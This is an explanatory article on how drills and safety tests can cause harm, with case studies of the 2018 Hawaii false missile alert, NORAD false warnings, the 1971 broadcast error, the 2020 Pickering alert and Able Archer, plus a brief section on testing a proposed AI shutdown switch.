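# Drills and safety tests that caused real accidents or false alarms

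## What are drills and safety tests, and how can they cause harm?

Hospitals, power stations, ships and governments keep equipment, procedures and trained people ready to stop or limit disasters that may never happen. Together these make up an organisation's emergency capability. A building's emergency capability against fire includes its smoke detectors, alarm bells, extinguishers, exit routes and staff who know how to clear the floors. Most of this sits unused, so organisations rehearse it in drills and check it with tests. Occasionally a drill or test itself causes harm. In 1986 a test of backup power at Chernobyl ended with the destruction of the reactor, and in 2018 a drill in Hawaii led to a false public warning of a missile attack.

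In a drill, people practise what they would do in an emergency. For example, office staff hear the fire bell, walk down the stairs and gather in the car park. A safety test checks whether equipment or a whole system is safe, or whether its protection works. A technician might spray test smoke at a detector to see whether the bell rings. A fire drill can also test the alarm, for instance by revealing that nobody on the third floor can hear the bell.

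The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) uses the word "drill" more narrowly. Its *Exercise Descriptions* defines a drill as a supervised activity that usually checks one function in one organisation, such as evacuation. Larger events have separate names. A functional exercise runs in real time but usually only simulates the movement of people and equipment, while a full-scale exercise may send several agencies to the scene to act as if the incident were real. In ordinary speech, all of these are drills, and this broader sense is more useful for studying accidents because the danger depends less on the label than on how much the exercise affects real operations.

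A live test is a drill or safety test that uses the working system, so a mistake has real effects. Cutting the mains supply to an occupied hospital to see whether its generator picks up the load is a live test, but running a spare generator on a workshop bench is not. A tabletop exercise is at the other extreme, with participants talking through an imaginary emergency without operating any equipment.

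A false alarm is a warning of an emergency that does not exist, as when burnt toast sets off a smoke detector. A drill can cause one if people who hear the alarm do not know it is a drill.

### Why idle equipment needs testing

A backup generator is a standby system, meaning it sits idle until an emergency. During that time its starter battery may go flat without anyone noticing. This is a hidden fault, which only a test or a real emergency reveals. A real event in which someone needs the system, here a power cut, is called a demand. Demands can be rare. The International Electrotechnical Commission's *mode of operation (SIL)* defines a safety system as working in "low demand mode" if demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests.

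*Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (Nowlan and Heap, 1978), a book that United Airlines produced for the US Department of Defense, explains why some failures go unnoticed in normal operation. It calls a function evident if the crew will notice its failure during their normal duties, and hidden if they will not. Crews were the source of 66.1 per cent of the failure reports made away from the maintenance base on one fleet of Boeing 747s in 1975, but they cannot notice every failure. An engine's fire detector is active for the whole flight, yet when there is no fire, the crew cannot tell a failed detector from a working one. The fire extinguisher is inactive until the crew set it off, so they find out whether it works only when they use it.

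A hidden fault has no immediate consequences, but according to Nowlan and Heap it raises the likelihood of a multiple failure, such as a fire when the extinguisher is dead. Three of their four basic maintenance tasks (inspection for early signs of trouble, overhaul, and replacement at a fixed age) are meant to prevent failures. The fourth, failure-finding inspection, is used to check whether hidden functions have already failed.

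Other authorities give the same reason for testing. *Demand Mode of Operation Safety Systems*, an entry in the oil-drilling industry's IADC Lexicon, reprints an international standards definition of equipment that is usually on standby, can have hidden failures, and generally needs periodic tests to reveal them. HSE's *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, which is guidance for British safety inspectors, recommends periodic testing to find dangerous undetected faults.

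Nowlan and Heap observed that designers can usually make a hidden function evident, for instance by adding instruments. This only partly replaces testing, because an instrument covers only what it measures. A light can show that a generator's battery is charged, but not that the engine will turn over. Never testing the generator is therefore also risky, because the owner is relying on a machine in unknown condition.

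### Four routes to harm

Nuclear engineers had to consider the harms of testing early on, because regulators required so many tests. *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks* (Kim, Martorell and colleagues, 1992), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, separates the risk that a test detects from the risk that it causes. The caused risks it lists are unplanned reactor shutdowns, equipment wear, parts that staff leave in the wrong position, and the time equipment is out of service during the test. It also notes radiation exposure of staff, which its calculation of reactor damage could not capture. The study was about hardware, so it had no reason to consider the public mistaking an exercise for a real emergency. With that included, drills and tests cause harm in four ways.

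A test may push a working system into a dangerous state. For example, a water company might check an emergency valve by slamming it shut at full flow, and the pressure surge could burst a nearby main that had coped with ordinary use for decades. Kim and colleagues described a real mechanism of this type at some nuclear plants, where operators test the main steam isolation valves by partly closing them, typically by 10 per cent, while the reactor is running. An operator's slip or faulty test equipment can close a valve completely. The plant then loses some of its capacity to carry heat away, the reactor may have to shut down, and other safety systems have to work to prevent core damage.

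People may mistake a drill for a real emergency. Suppose a harbour office rehearses its response to a chemical leak, and a clerk reads the practice message over the open radio channel without the words "exercise only". A ferry captain turns hard away from the port and runs aground. All the equipment worked, and the damage came from a reasonable response to a false alarm. People who obey warnings promptly are therefore more exposed to this kind of harm than people who ignore them.

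The test may leave protection switched off or damaged. For example, a technician might close the valve that feeds a warehouse's sprinklers so that she can test the pump without soaking the stock, then be interrupted by a phone call and forget to reopen it. A fire three weeks later would burn unchecked. Duplicate equipment does not always help, because the same person may make the same mistake on both copies. Kim and colleagues gave the example of an operator who closes two isolation valves for a test and reopens neither. Tests can also cause damage gradually, as when repeated starts bring an engine closer to failure. This is the hardest of the four routes to see, because the test is logged as a success even though it has left the kind of hidden fault that tests are meant to find.

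Finally, a drill may hurt its own participants. For example, a resident might fall on the stairs and break a hip while a care home practises a night evacuation. Moving frail people down a staircase in the dark is dangerous even without a fire, so the drill can cause harm even if nothing malfunctions and nobody is deceived. FEMA's manual for exercise planners, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020), calls for monitoring of safety issues during full-scale exercises, particularly those that come from props and special effects.

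### When a test counts as the cause

Harm is test-caused if it would not have happened at that time without the exercise, assuming the same day, equipment and weather. An accident on the day of a test may have had another cause.

This question does not settle who was to blame. The test also need not be the only cause, since an accident can require both a test and bad design. The flood in the water company's district needed both a pressure surge and a pipe too weak to withstand it. A "no" does not mean that the test was a mistake, because a test that does some harm may prevent more.

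A hospital's backup generator shows how easily three different situations blur into one another.

Suppose a backup generator works on Monday. A technician tests it, finds nothing wrong, and leaves the fuel valve shut. On Thursday the mains power fails and the generator does not start. The test caused the harm, even though it came three days later, because the generator would have started if the technician had not tested it.

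Suppose instead that a crack has been growing in the generator for months. During the test run, the cracked part breaks and a fragment injures the technician. The injury counts as test-caused because the technician would have been unhurt that day without the test. The words "at that time" allow for this without implying that the generator was healthy before the test. But the next power cut might well have broken the same part while patients depended on the machine, so a fair account must also credit the test with exposing the crack.

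Or suppose that a storm brings down the power line during the generator's test run. The line would have fallen anyway, so the test did not cause the power cut. But the test may still have caused the harm that followed. If the technician had already taken the generator apart when the line fell, the wards went dark because of the test.

Investigators may struggle to tell whether a test created a fault or triggered one that was already there. The IADC Lexicon defines *Failure Due to Demand* as a failure triggered by the change of state itself. Examples include a diesel engine that jams on starting and a relay spring that snaps, which depends on how many times the relay has switched rather than how long it has been in operation. The engine may have had no detectable fault a minute earlier. Kim and colleagues divided failures into those that build up with time on standby and those that come with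 use. If the jam developed while the engine stood idle, the test was useful because it revealed the problem, but if starting damages the engine, each test shortens its life. A single jam looks much the same either way, so investigators need records of many starts to distinguish the two.

### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Chernobyl and Hawaii show that exercises can go badly wrong, but we can't tell from them how often this happens. Calculating a rate requires the number of harmful exercises and the total number of exercises, and a collection of famous cases supplies only part of the first. The same twenty disasters would mean a rate of one in a hundred if there were 2,000 tests, but one in a million if there were 20 million. The total is hard to find because a fire drill that goes smoothly is recorded, at most, as a line in a logbook.

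Even the nuclear industry, with its formal incident reports, has had difficulty working out how often tests cause harm. In *Risk Effectiveness Evaluation of Surveillance Testing*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues used the 1985 event reports of 30 boiling water reactors to estimate how often a test of the steam isolation valves upsets the plant. The reports recorded only the tests that went wrong, so to get the total number of tests, the researchers had to assume that every plant ran one each quarter, or 120 in the year. But their data showed that some plants tested more often, including one that tested every two weeks. If all 30 had tested every two weeks, the total would have been about 780, and the same number of mishaps would have implied a chance per test less than a sixth as large.

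Publicity also doesn't show which of the four routes is the most common. A false missile warning makes headlines around the world, but a twisted ankle on a fire escape or a sprinkler valve left shut for a month without a fire does not. The benefits of drills and tests are even harder to see. A technician who finds and replaces a flat battery may have prevented a death in the next power cut, but nobody will ever be able to identify anyone who was saved.

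A single well-investigated accident can show that a drill or test can cause harm in a particular way, how it happens step by step, and some idea of how bad the outcome can be. Estimating how often such harm occurs also requires a count of the exercises in which nothing went wrong.

### The question of an AI shutdown

Politicians in the United States are considering ways to switch off a dangerous AI system quickly, an emergency capability that has rarely been needed. In September 2026 California's governor asked a panel of experts to consider such a "kill switch", according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026). In late November, Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a post on a risk-management blog, listed three Californian and federal shutdown proposals, none of which had yet become law.

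A kill switch for AI would be a standby system, and like any other it could have hidden faults. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that in two recent events, data centres kept running on their own backup power after losing their grid connection, an obstacle that a plan on paper could easily underrate. The obvious way to find such problems is a shutdown rehearsal, in which operators stop AI systems, in part or in full, and then restart them. But that would be a live test on services that many organisations use every day, and *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a switch-off could disrupt their operations around the world.

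## How did a drill send Hawaii a false missile warning?

On Saturday 13 January 2018, an officer of the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency sent the whole state a real missile warning during a drill. The officer apparently mistook the drill for an attack. None of the equipment malfunctioned. The agency took 38 minutes to correct the warning over the same channels.

### From the warning centre to the phone

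Hawaii law requires the agency to run a communications centre that is staffed at all times (Hawaii Revised Statutes, *State warning point*, 2022). Staff at such centres write their alerts in commercial software, according to a review by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department (DHS OIG, *FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)*, 2018). The software sends each alert to IPAWS, FEMA's national message hub, which authenticates it and passes it on. Radio and television stations then interrupt their programmes with it through the Emergency Alert System, and mobile networks send it to phones as a Wireless Emergency Alert. Nobody has to sign up for these (City and County of Honolulu, 2026). The warning centre controls Hawaii's outdoor sirens separately, from another computer.

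Nobody checks whether an alert is true after the warning centre sends it. FEMA officials told the inspector general that their staff cannot see local emergencies and so cannot recognise a mistaken alert. Broadcasters and phone companies have no discretion to question one either, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (McGinnis, 2018), Senate testimony on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them. Most stations received the Hawaii alert within seconds and retransmitted it. Speed matters because a missile from North Korea, the threat Hawaii was preparing for, would have left perhaps 12 to 15 minutes of warning. But passing alerts on without checking them meant that only the warning centre could prevent a false one.

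### A drill on the working system

The state appointed Bruce Oliveira, a retired brigadier general, to investigate. His report, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), reproduced the 20-step checklist that staff followed for a missile attack. A drill covered only the first seven steps. Staff pretended to sound the sirens, call the counties and shut the building's steel doors, all of which the checklist marks "simulated". It marks activating the Emergency Alert System "actual", which appears to mean that staff operated the real alert software.

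That software, AlertSense, had a drop-down menu in which "Test missile alert" sent a message inside the agency and "Missile alert" sent one to the public. Every drill therefore used the live system, and one wrong menu choice could send a statewide warning.

The agency had adopted AlertSense only in mid-December 2017 and had given staff no technical training beyond its basic use. It had told each shift to run through the checklist at least twice a week. AlertSense records showed 26 successful runs before 13 January, apparently all within about a month. Oliveira found the training records too poor to establish exactly how often staff had practised.

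In December the agency had also held three formal no-notice drills, with a written plan and an evaluation guide that followed FEMA's exercise manual. The shifts ran their own drills, including the one on 13 January, outside that programme and without its controls.

### The morning of 13 January

Shortly before 8:00, the supervisor of the midnight shift prepared a recording for a drill at the change of shift. The day shift came in at 8:03. According to the FCC's *Hawaii Emergency Management Agency’s January 13, 2018 False Ballistic Missile Alert* (2018), a preliminary report, the supervisor rang the warning centre at 8:05 and pretended to be US Pacific Command, the military headquarters that would report a real missile. Oliveira gave the time of the call as 8:06. A colleague switched the call to the loudspeaker.

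The recording began and ended with the words "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE", but the middle was the text of a live alert, including "THIS IS NOT A DRILL".

Staff from both shifts started the checklist. One pretended to sound the sirens and another started a countdown to impact. The officer at the alert terminal logged in, waited for a colleague to announce the siren step, and chose "Missile alert". The software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" and he clicked "yes". At 8:07 phones across Hawaii showed the message "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL."

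The FCC, Oliveira and the inspector general each drew up a timeline of what followed. Theirs differ by a minute or so in places.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | Staff in the warning centre receive the alert on their own phones. A colleague who rings in learns that it is false. |
| 8:09 | The governor learns that it is false. Staff tell the counties over a dedicated line that there is no missile. |
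| 8:10 | The agency tells Pacific Command and the Honolulu police that there has been no launch. |
| 8:12 | The agency cancels the alert. This stops further transmission but sends no new message. |
| 8:13 | The agency starts ringing round, and its telephone lines become congested. |
| 8:19 | A local news app tells its users that the alert was a mistake. |
| 8:20 | The agency issues its first public correction, on social media. |
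| 8:24 | The governor reposts the correction. |
| 8:26 | The agency rings FEMA for advice and gets no answer. |
| 8:27 | The agency decides which type of alert to use for the correction. |
| 8:30 | FEMA answers a second call and agrees with the choice. |
| 8:31 | An agency official logs in remotely and begins to write the correction. |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, radio and television. |

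### Why the alert went out

In the first days, officials said the officer had sent the warning by accident, and an agency spokesman told the Washington Post that he had picked the real alert instead of the test one. A different account emerged on 30 January. In a written statement, the officer said that he had believed the attack was real, and that he had heard "This is not a drill" but not the word "exercise".

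The FCC could not check this with him directly because he declined an interview. It had only the written statement that the state agency had passed on, Maui Now reported. In its preliminary findings, the commission said it was unclear whether he had mistaken the drill for an attack or had known it was a drill and sent the alert by accident, according to Next TV's *FCC*. By April it had concluded that he "believed that the missile threat was real", according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

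That conclusion is plausible, though it relies heavily on the officer's own account. Colleagues told Oliveira that he had confused drills and real events at least twice before. But state officials said the five other workers present all recognised the call as a drill, and someone who had clicked the wrong line would have had a motive to claim an honest mistake. The officer later said that the call had gone onto the loudspeaker partway through the message. That could explain why he missed the opening "exercise", but not the one at the end.

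A clearer menu would help prevent a false alert if an officer knows it is a drill and is about to click the wrong line, but not if he thinks a missile is coming and wants to send the real alert. The software's question was little use in either case, because it did not specify which alert was about to go out, and an officer who believed in the attack would have answered "yes" anyway.

The recording said "This is not a drill," which gave the employee who sent the alert a reason to believe the threat was real. Investigators disagreed about how the phrase got there. The FCC found that the supervisor's recording departed from the agency's script for the drill. Oliveira wrote that the supervisor had taken the text from the checklist manual, which would mean the agency's own instructions contained the mistake. He recommended removing "Real world" and "This is not a drill" from the version that staff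 used for practice.

The people being tested were also unsupervised when the drill began. McGinnis told the Senate that the midnight supervisor had given the day supervisor no written notice of the drill and had mentioned it only minutes beforehand. The day supervisor assumed that the outgoing shift would carry it out, and he was not in the room when it started.

The agency had no procedure to stop one person from sending a missile warning alone. McGinnis argued that requiring a second officer's approval would have prevented the false alert, since none of the officer's colleagues thought the attack was real. This was the only weakness whose repair would have prevented the alert under either account of what the officer was thinking.

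### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The staff knew almost at once that the alert was false, but they were slow to say so because they had no correction ready to send.

The software could cancel an alert, but this only kept it from reaching people who had not yet received it, such as passengers on a flight. Everyone else still had the missile warning on their phones, with no sign that it had been canceled. The cancellation was also slow. According to Oliveira, a colleague told the officer to send it, but he sat without responding, and another employee took over his mouse.

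About 20 minutes passed between the false alert and the decision on what type of message to use for the correction. Consulting FEMA and logging in took about four more minutes, and writing and sending the message took 14.

At first, public attention centred on FEMA. The governor said that afternoon that the state had needed FEMA's authorisation. Oliveira found that the state agency had mistakenly believed it had to consult FEMA, but staff told the DHS OIG that they knew they did not need permission and wanted advice because the original alert was so serious. Either way, staff first called FEMA at 8:26 and FEMA answered at 8:30, so waiting for FEMA explains only a few of the 38 minutes.

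The correction also spread slowly through unofficial channels. The agency's phone lines were jammed as it tried to get the word out. Its checklist had no step for alerting the public information officer, whose job was to speak to the media. The governor knew the alert was false by 8:09 but did not repost the correction until 8:24, and later said he had forgotten his Twitter login. The agency's own tweet reached only people who followed its account or saw someone repeat it.

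The agency's planners had already noticed that the checklist needed an "all clear" message. Oliveira concluded that if they had developed one in the preceding two months, the official correction would not have been delayed. The 26 practice runs could not have revealed the gap because each ended at step seven, long before the steps for standing down, and even those steps included no message to the public. The formal review of the December exercises did not mention the problem either.

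The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, published in April 2018, concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the false alert and the delay in withdrawing it. The two problems needed separate remedies, because requiring a second person's approval might have stopped the alert but would not have helped to withdraw it.

### What people did and felt

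FCC officials told Congress that the alert caused "widespread panic", but surveys suggest that many people were more uncertain than panicked. Ling and Oppegaard (2021) questioned 418 people for *THIS IS NOT A DRILL* and found that 28 per cent initially believed the alert, 45 per cent were unsure and 27 per cent did not believe it.

The agency had not activated the sirens, which was one reason to doubt the warning. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) later confirmed that they would have sounded in a real attack. But some residents reported hearing sirens, so the sirens were not a reliable clue that day.

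In *Death was not in the agenda for the day*, DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues (2019) asked volunteers recruited through social media and email what they had done after the alert. Most did not take shelter immediately, according to *Don't panic*, the University of Georgia's summary of the results. They looked for more information, checked what others were doing and contacted people they knew, which disaster researchers call "milling". This helped people discover that the alert was false, but in a real attack it would have used up some of the few minutes available for finding shelter. Since the participants had volunteered online, they may have been unusually likely to look for news there.

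Some people described feeling resigned to death and having symptoms of traumatic stress afterwards. One man had a heart attack minutes after saying what he thought was a final goodbye to his children, but he survived. Many 911 calls did not get through, which could have endangered anyone who needed an ambulance for an unrelated reason.

The psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver tried to measure how long the distress lasted. They analysed 1.2 million tweets that 14,830 people posted from six weeks before the alert to 18 days after it (UC Irvine, 2019). They chose users who followed local organisations because those users were likely to live in Hawaii. A computer program counted the tweets that contained anxiety words such as "afraid" or "worried".

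Warren (2019), in *Hawaiian tweeters displayed heightened anxiety for days after false missile alert*, reports that the share of tweets showing anxiety rose from a steady 3 per cent or so to about 8 per cent on the day of the alert. The share kept climbing until the correction at 8:45 and took two days to settle. Earlier corrections on Twitter did not stop the rise, and some users were unsure whether to believe them.

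Jones and Silver also divided users by how anxious their earlier tweets had been. Those who had used no anxiety words before the alert took 41 hours to settle at a stable level, which was still higher than before. A middle group took 23 hours. The most anxious group used fewer anxiety words after the alert than before, and the researchers suggested that a brush with death might have put their other worries into perspective. The way users were grouped could also explain these changes, because people selected for an unusually anxious few weeks will often seem calmer in the next few, and people selected for using no anxiety words can't use fewer.

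The method is also limited because Twitter users are not typical of the population and, as Warren notes, the emotional words people use may be a poor guide to what they feel. The sharp rise on the morning of the alert is hard to explain any other way, but the exact recovery times are less certain.

In *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019) at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) read tweets for their content instead of counting words. They searched for terms such as "ballistic" and "shelter" and found 127,125 tweets from that morning. After removing reposts and quotations, they had 14,530 original tweets, with 5,880 from the 38 minutes before the correction and 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it.

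Before the correction, people tried to make sense of the alert, passed it on, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. Afterwards, they still expressed fear, but they also began to blame the agency, particularly for the delay, and to say that they had not known how to shelter from a missile. Some asked how they could trust the next warning. The researchers did not establish how common these reactions were among Hawaii's residents, and they acknowledged that they might have misread the tone or sincerity of some tweets.

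People did not know how to shelter, which was a weakness in the state's emergency preparedness separate from the false alert. The same lack of knowledge would have done far more harm in a real missile attack. The false alert revealed this weakness, but a survey could have done so without frightening people.

### What changed afterwards

The agency suspended its missile drills during the investigation and dismissed the officer, and its administrator resigned. The changes to procedures mattered more, because without them the next officer would have had the same menu and could still have sent an alert alone.

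The agency began to require two people to approve an alert. Fowlkes (2018), in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings*, told Congress that this applied to tests as well as live alerts. This matters because an officer may send a real alert thinking it is a test. Oliveira wanted the software to enforce the rule by requiring a supervisor's password, and to state in its prompt exactly which alert was about to go out.

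Two-person confirmation takes extra time, which is scarce in a missile attack, and it fails if both people believe the same false report. It would probably have worked in Hawaii because the officer was surrounded by colleagues who knew it was a drill.

The agency also prepared a retraction in advance, which, unlike two-person confirmation, is useful whatever caused the mistake. Oliveira recorded that on the day of the accident the agency installed a faster way to issue cancellations, and that on 24 January it added an "all clear" option to the menu. The FCC advised other authorities to send corrections over every system that had carried the false alert. Someone who received the warning on a phone may never see a correction on Twitter.

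To keep drills from causing the same confusion, Oliveira recommended removing the phrases used in a real attack and no longer holding drills at shift changes. The Associated Press (2018) reported that the FCC also advised agencies to avoid "this is not a drill" in practice messages. Removing this wording makes drills a little less realistic, but staff no longer have to decide which half of a contradictory message to believe.

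Both investigations also recommended moving practice off the live system. Oliveira proposed a separate simulation computer, and the FCC pointed to FEMA's closed test laboratory, where an officer who picks the wrong option would not send an alert to the public. But laboratory tests cannot show whether a real alert would reach every television station and phone, so some testing still has to involve the public network.

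In July 2018 the FCC adopted rules allowing "live code" tests of the alert system and setting out how broadcasters could voluntarily take part. A broadcast alert carries a code for the type of emergency, and a live code test uses the code for a real one, so that broadcasters and the public can practise with what they would actually receive. Unlike a surprise drill with an ambiguous recording, such a test is organised openly as a public exercise, though it uses more of the real system.

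The same rules required broadcasters and other participants in the Emergency Alert System to report false alerts to the FCC. Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel had called for a reporting mechanism in April (Rosenworcel (2018), in *Statement of FCC Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel on Release of Final Report*). Authorities had sent more than 36,000 alerts through IPAWS between April 2012 and January 2018, but the inspector general found that FEMA did not officially track the mistakes among them.

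## When else have exercises been mistaken for real emergencies?

Almost half a century before the Hawaii alert, an operator running a routine test picked the real message instead of the practice one and sent a false warning of a national emergency to radio and television stations across the United States. Officials in Hawaii at first said the same mistake had caused their alert.

### The wrong tape, February 1971

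The American alert network at the time was the Emergency Broadcast System. Its messages came from the National Warning Center, inside the Cheyenne Mountain base of NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Blakemore wrote for the History channel that the centre could reach every station over a special teletype network, and that in theory the president could then address the whole country within ten minutes. Staff tested the link every Saturday. Flawn Williams, who worked at Channel 44 in Chicago, recalled for the Goethe-Institut that the test message usually arrived at about 8:30 a.m.

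On 20 February 1971 the operator, W.S. Eberhardt, put in the wrong tape and sent the stations a message meant for a real emergency. When the centre's staff realised the mistake, they could not find the code word needed to cancel the message. Six attempts to cancel it without the code word failed. A valid cancellation, with the code word "impish", went out more than 40 minutes after the first message.

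Hoffbeck (2020), drawing on newspapers of the time, wrote that radio listeners in North Dakota feared a nuclear attack for 18 minutes. The two figures probably measure different things, since a station could learn the truth by telephone before the official cancellation arrived. Both come from later retellings, so they are less reliable than the figures for the cases below that had a published official inquiry.

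President Nixon ordered an investigation. The investigators told the centre to keep the real tape in a desk drawer five feet from the transmitter, instead of next to the test tape. This crude fix dealt with the actual mistake, because an operator reaching for the test tape would now have to open a drawer to pick up the real one. It did nothing about the missing code word, which had kept the false message in force for most of those 40 minutes.

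### Simulated missiles at NORAD, November 1979

Eight years later, a false warning from the same mountain went to military commanders instead of the public. On 9 November 1979, engineers were testing new attack-warning software. According to the U.S. Space Force, the plan was to simulate a third world war on an offline backup computer. But the simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display and on the screens of other command posts.

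Software that was simulating an attack for a test somehow transferred its output to the live display. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, calls this a distortion. NORAD's investigators spent four months trying to find out how the output had reached the display. Their commander, Hartinger (1980), told the head of the Air Force that they could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

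The most detailed record of the next few minutes is in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos that includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, had noticed that the picture made no sense, because the launch-detection satellites and the radars were working and had detected nothing. An emergency conference of officers judged the warning false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

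The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, counting from when the test data appeared to when NORAD formally assessed that no attack was under way. Brown counted until the conference reached its verdict, which may explain why his figure differs.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's emergency command plane had left Andrews Air Force Base without him. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but the political scientist Scott Sagan later pointed out that there had been no earlier alert. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that such errors were extremely dangerous.

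The best-known story about that day may be about a different false alarm. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary, wrote that a 3 a.m. phone call woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, with news of about 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200, and in a third, a minute before he planned to phone the president, Brzezinski learned that the alarm was false. But according to a Defense Department statement in a British file published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, the test began at 10:50 a.m. on the US east coast. Gates's account fits better with a false alert in June 1980, which began at about 2:26 a.m.

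NORAD's staff had seen the risk of running tests on the working computers and had asked for a separate machine, but the request failed for lack of money. After the accident they got a $16 million test site in Colorado Springs with the equivalent of the computers inside the mountain, according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors. Engineers could try out new software there, and even overload it, without touching the live system. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), by US senators Hart and Goldwater, reports that approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two months.

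### The line checks of June 1980

The new site began operating in late September 1980, too late to help with two more false alerts that June. Those alerts began with a different kind of test, the messages NORAD constantly sent to other command posts to check that the lines were open. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go.

On 3 June a faulty chip began turning some of the zeros into 2s. Strategic Air Command's display showed two missiles, then more, and its duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no launches, and the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce and differed from one command post to another.

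To find the fault, NORAD ran its system in the same configuration as on 3 June and waited for the error to recur. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and false warnings again went out to the other command posts. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, even though the command posts had set up a continuous telephone conference after the first alert. An isolated copy of the system would have let the engineers look for the fault without alarming anyone.

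NORAD then changed the line check to a plain communications message with no space for missile numbers. It also installed a display of its outgoing warnings. Until then, its staff could not see what they were sending to the other command posts, so on 3 June they had correctly told Strategic Air Command that they had no sign of any missiles.

### The Pickering alert, January 2020

Ontario's emergency operations centre had a separate system for practice but still sent the public a false nuclear alert. The Government of Ontario explained how this happened in a published investigation.

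At every shift change, the duty officer logged in to the live alert system to check that it was accessible, then logged out. The officer next logged in to the training system and sent a practice alert, which could not leave that system. On 12 January 2020, the officer logged in to the live system, believed they had switched to the training one, and sent a ready-made message about the Pickering nuclear power station. The alert interrupted radio and television programmes and reached phones across the province at 7:23 a.m.

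The two systems looked alike, had identical message templates and could be open at the same time. Nothing on the training system was marked "exercise", and one person could send a live alert alone. The routine added to the risk because it included a visit to the live system immediately before a practice transmission.

The officer recognised the mistake at once and rang a supervisor at 7:25. The correction went out at 9:11, 108 minutes after the alert, almost three times as long as Hawaii took. Unlike Hawaii, Ontario had a written procedure for ending an alert sent in error, but the investigators found no sign that anyone referred to it that morning. The province had no message template for the procedure, and most supervisors had neither access to the alert system nor training in it.

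The supervisors spent much of the time deciding whether the correction should interrupt programmes and reach phones as the original alert had. An employee of Pelmorex, the company that runs the system, told the duty staff that the alert had expired and that they did not need to cancel it. Pelmorex later advised against sending a second alert. This was poor advice, because a message that did not interrupt programmes would not have gone directly to the public's phones, radios or televisions.

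By coincidence, some equipment at Pickering had briefly lost power at 1:21 that morning. An email about it reached senior officials at 8:03, so some of them were now dealing with what looked like a real event at the plant. The communications staff had drafted a correction by 8:10, and the deputy solicitor general had approved the wording by 8:43, but it took another 28 minutes to reach the public.

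The investigators also found that duty officers did not always send the required practice alert. The officers on duty that morning had taken a shortened training course in November because the centre was busy with a real flood evacuation. They needed more practice, but the accident would not have happened that morning if the officer had skipped the practice alert.

*Public Safety Alerting in Ontario* (2020), a presentation by Emergency Management Ontario to Canada's nuclear regulator, reports that by June 2020 the centre had introduced separate logins for the two systems, labelled every test message as a test and assigned two people to each check. The centre had also adopted a procedure for sending an "end alert" message immediately after a mistake. But it could not make the live system require two people for a real alert, because Pelmorex runs that system for the whole country, so it could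 only recommend the change to the council that oversees the system.

The separate logins are the most useful of these changes. NORAD's test site and Ontario's training system both kept practice data apart from real warnings, but the operator in Ontario could not easily tell which system they were using. An officer who has to enter a different password for the live system has one more chance to notice that it is live.

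### Able Archer, November 1983

The last case is Able Archer, an annual NATO exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for a nuclear attack on Soviet forces. No message went astray and no one pressed the wrong button, but the Soviet Union was watching, and it is disputed whether its leaders thought the November 1983 exercise might be cover for a real attack.

In a secret speech in 1981, Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told the agency that its main objective was not to miss enemy preparations for a nuclear strike. With those orders, the KGB could hardly ignore an exercise that rehearsed one. The National Security Archive (2018), which published the speech, concludes from this and other documents that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike under the cover of exercises, though "to varying degrees".

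During the exercise, the Soviet military reacted by putting fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany, according to US intelligence records that Jones and Hoffman describe in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, noticed signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising Western readiness in response. NATO had not issued a warning, so it had no correction to send. By one account, the wider war scare lasted for months.

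The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which advises the White House, reviewed the episode in 1990. It concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger", as quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The board also thought Soviet leaders believed Washington was seeking an advantage that might allow it to strike first.

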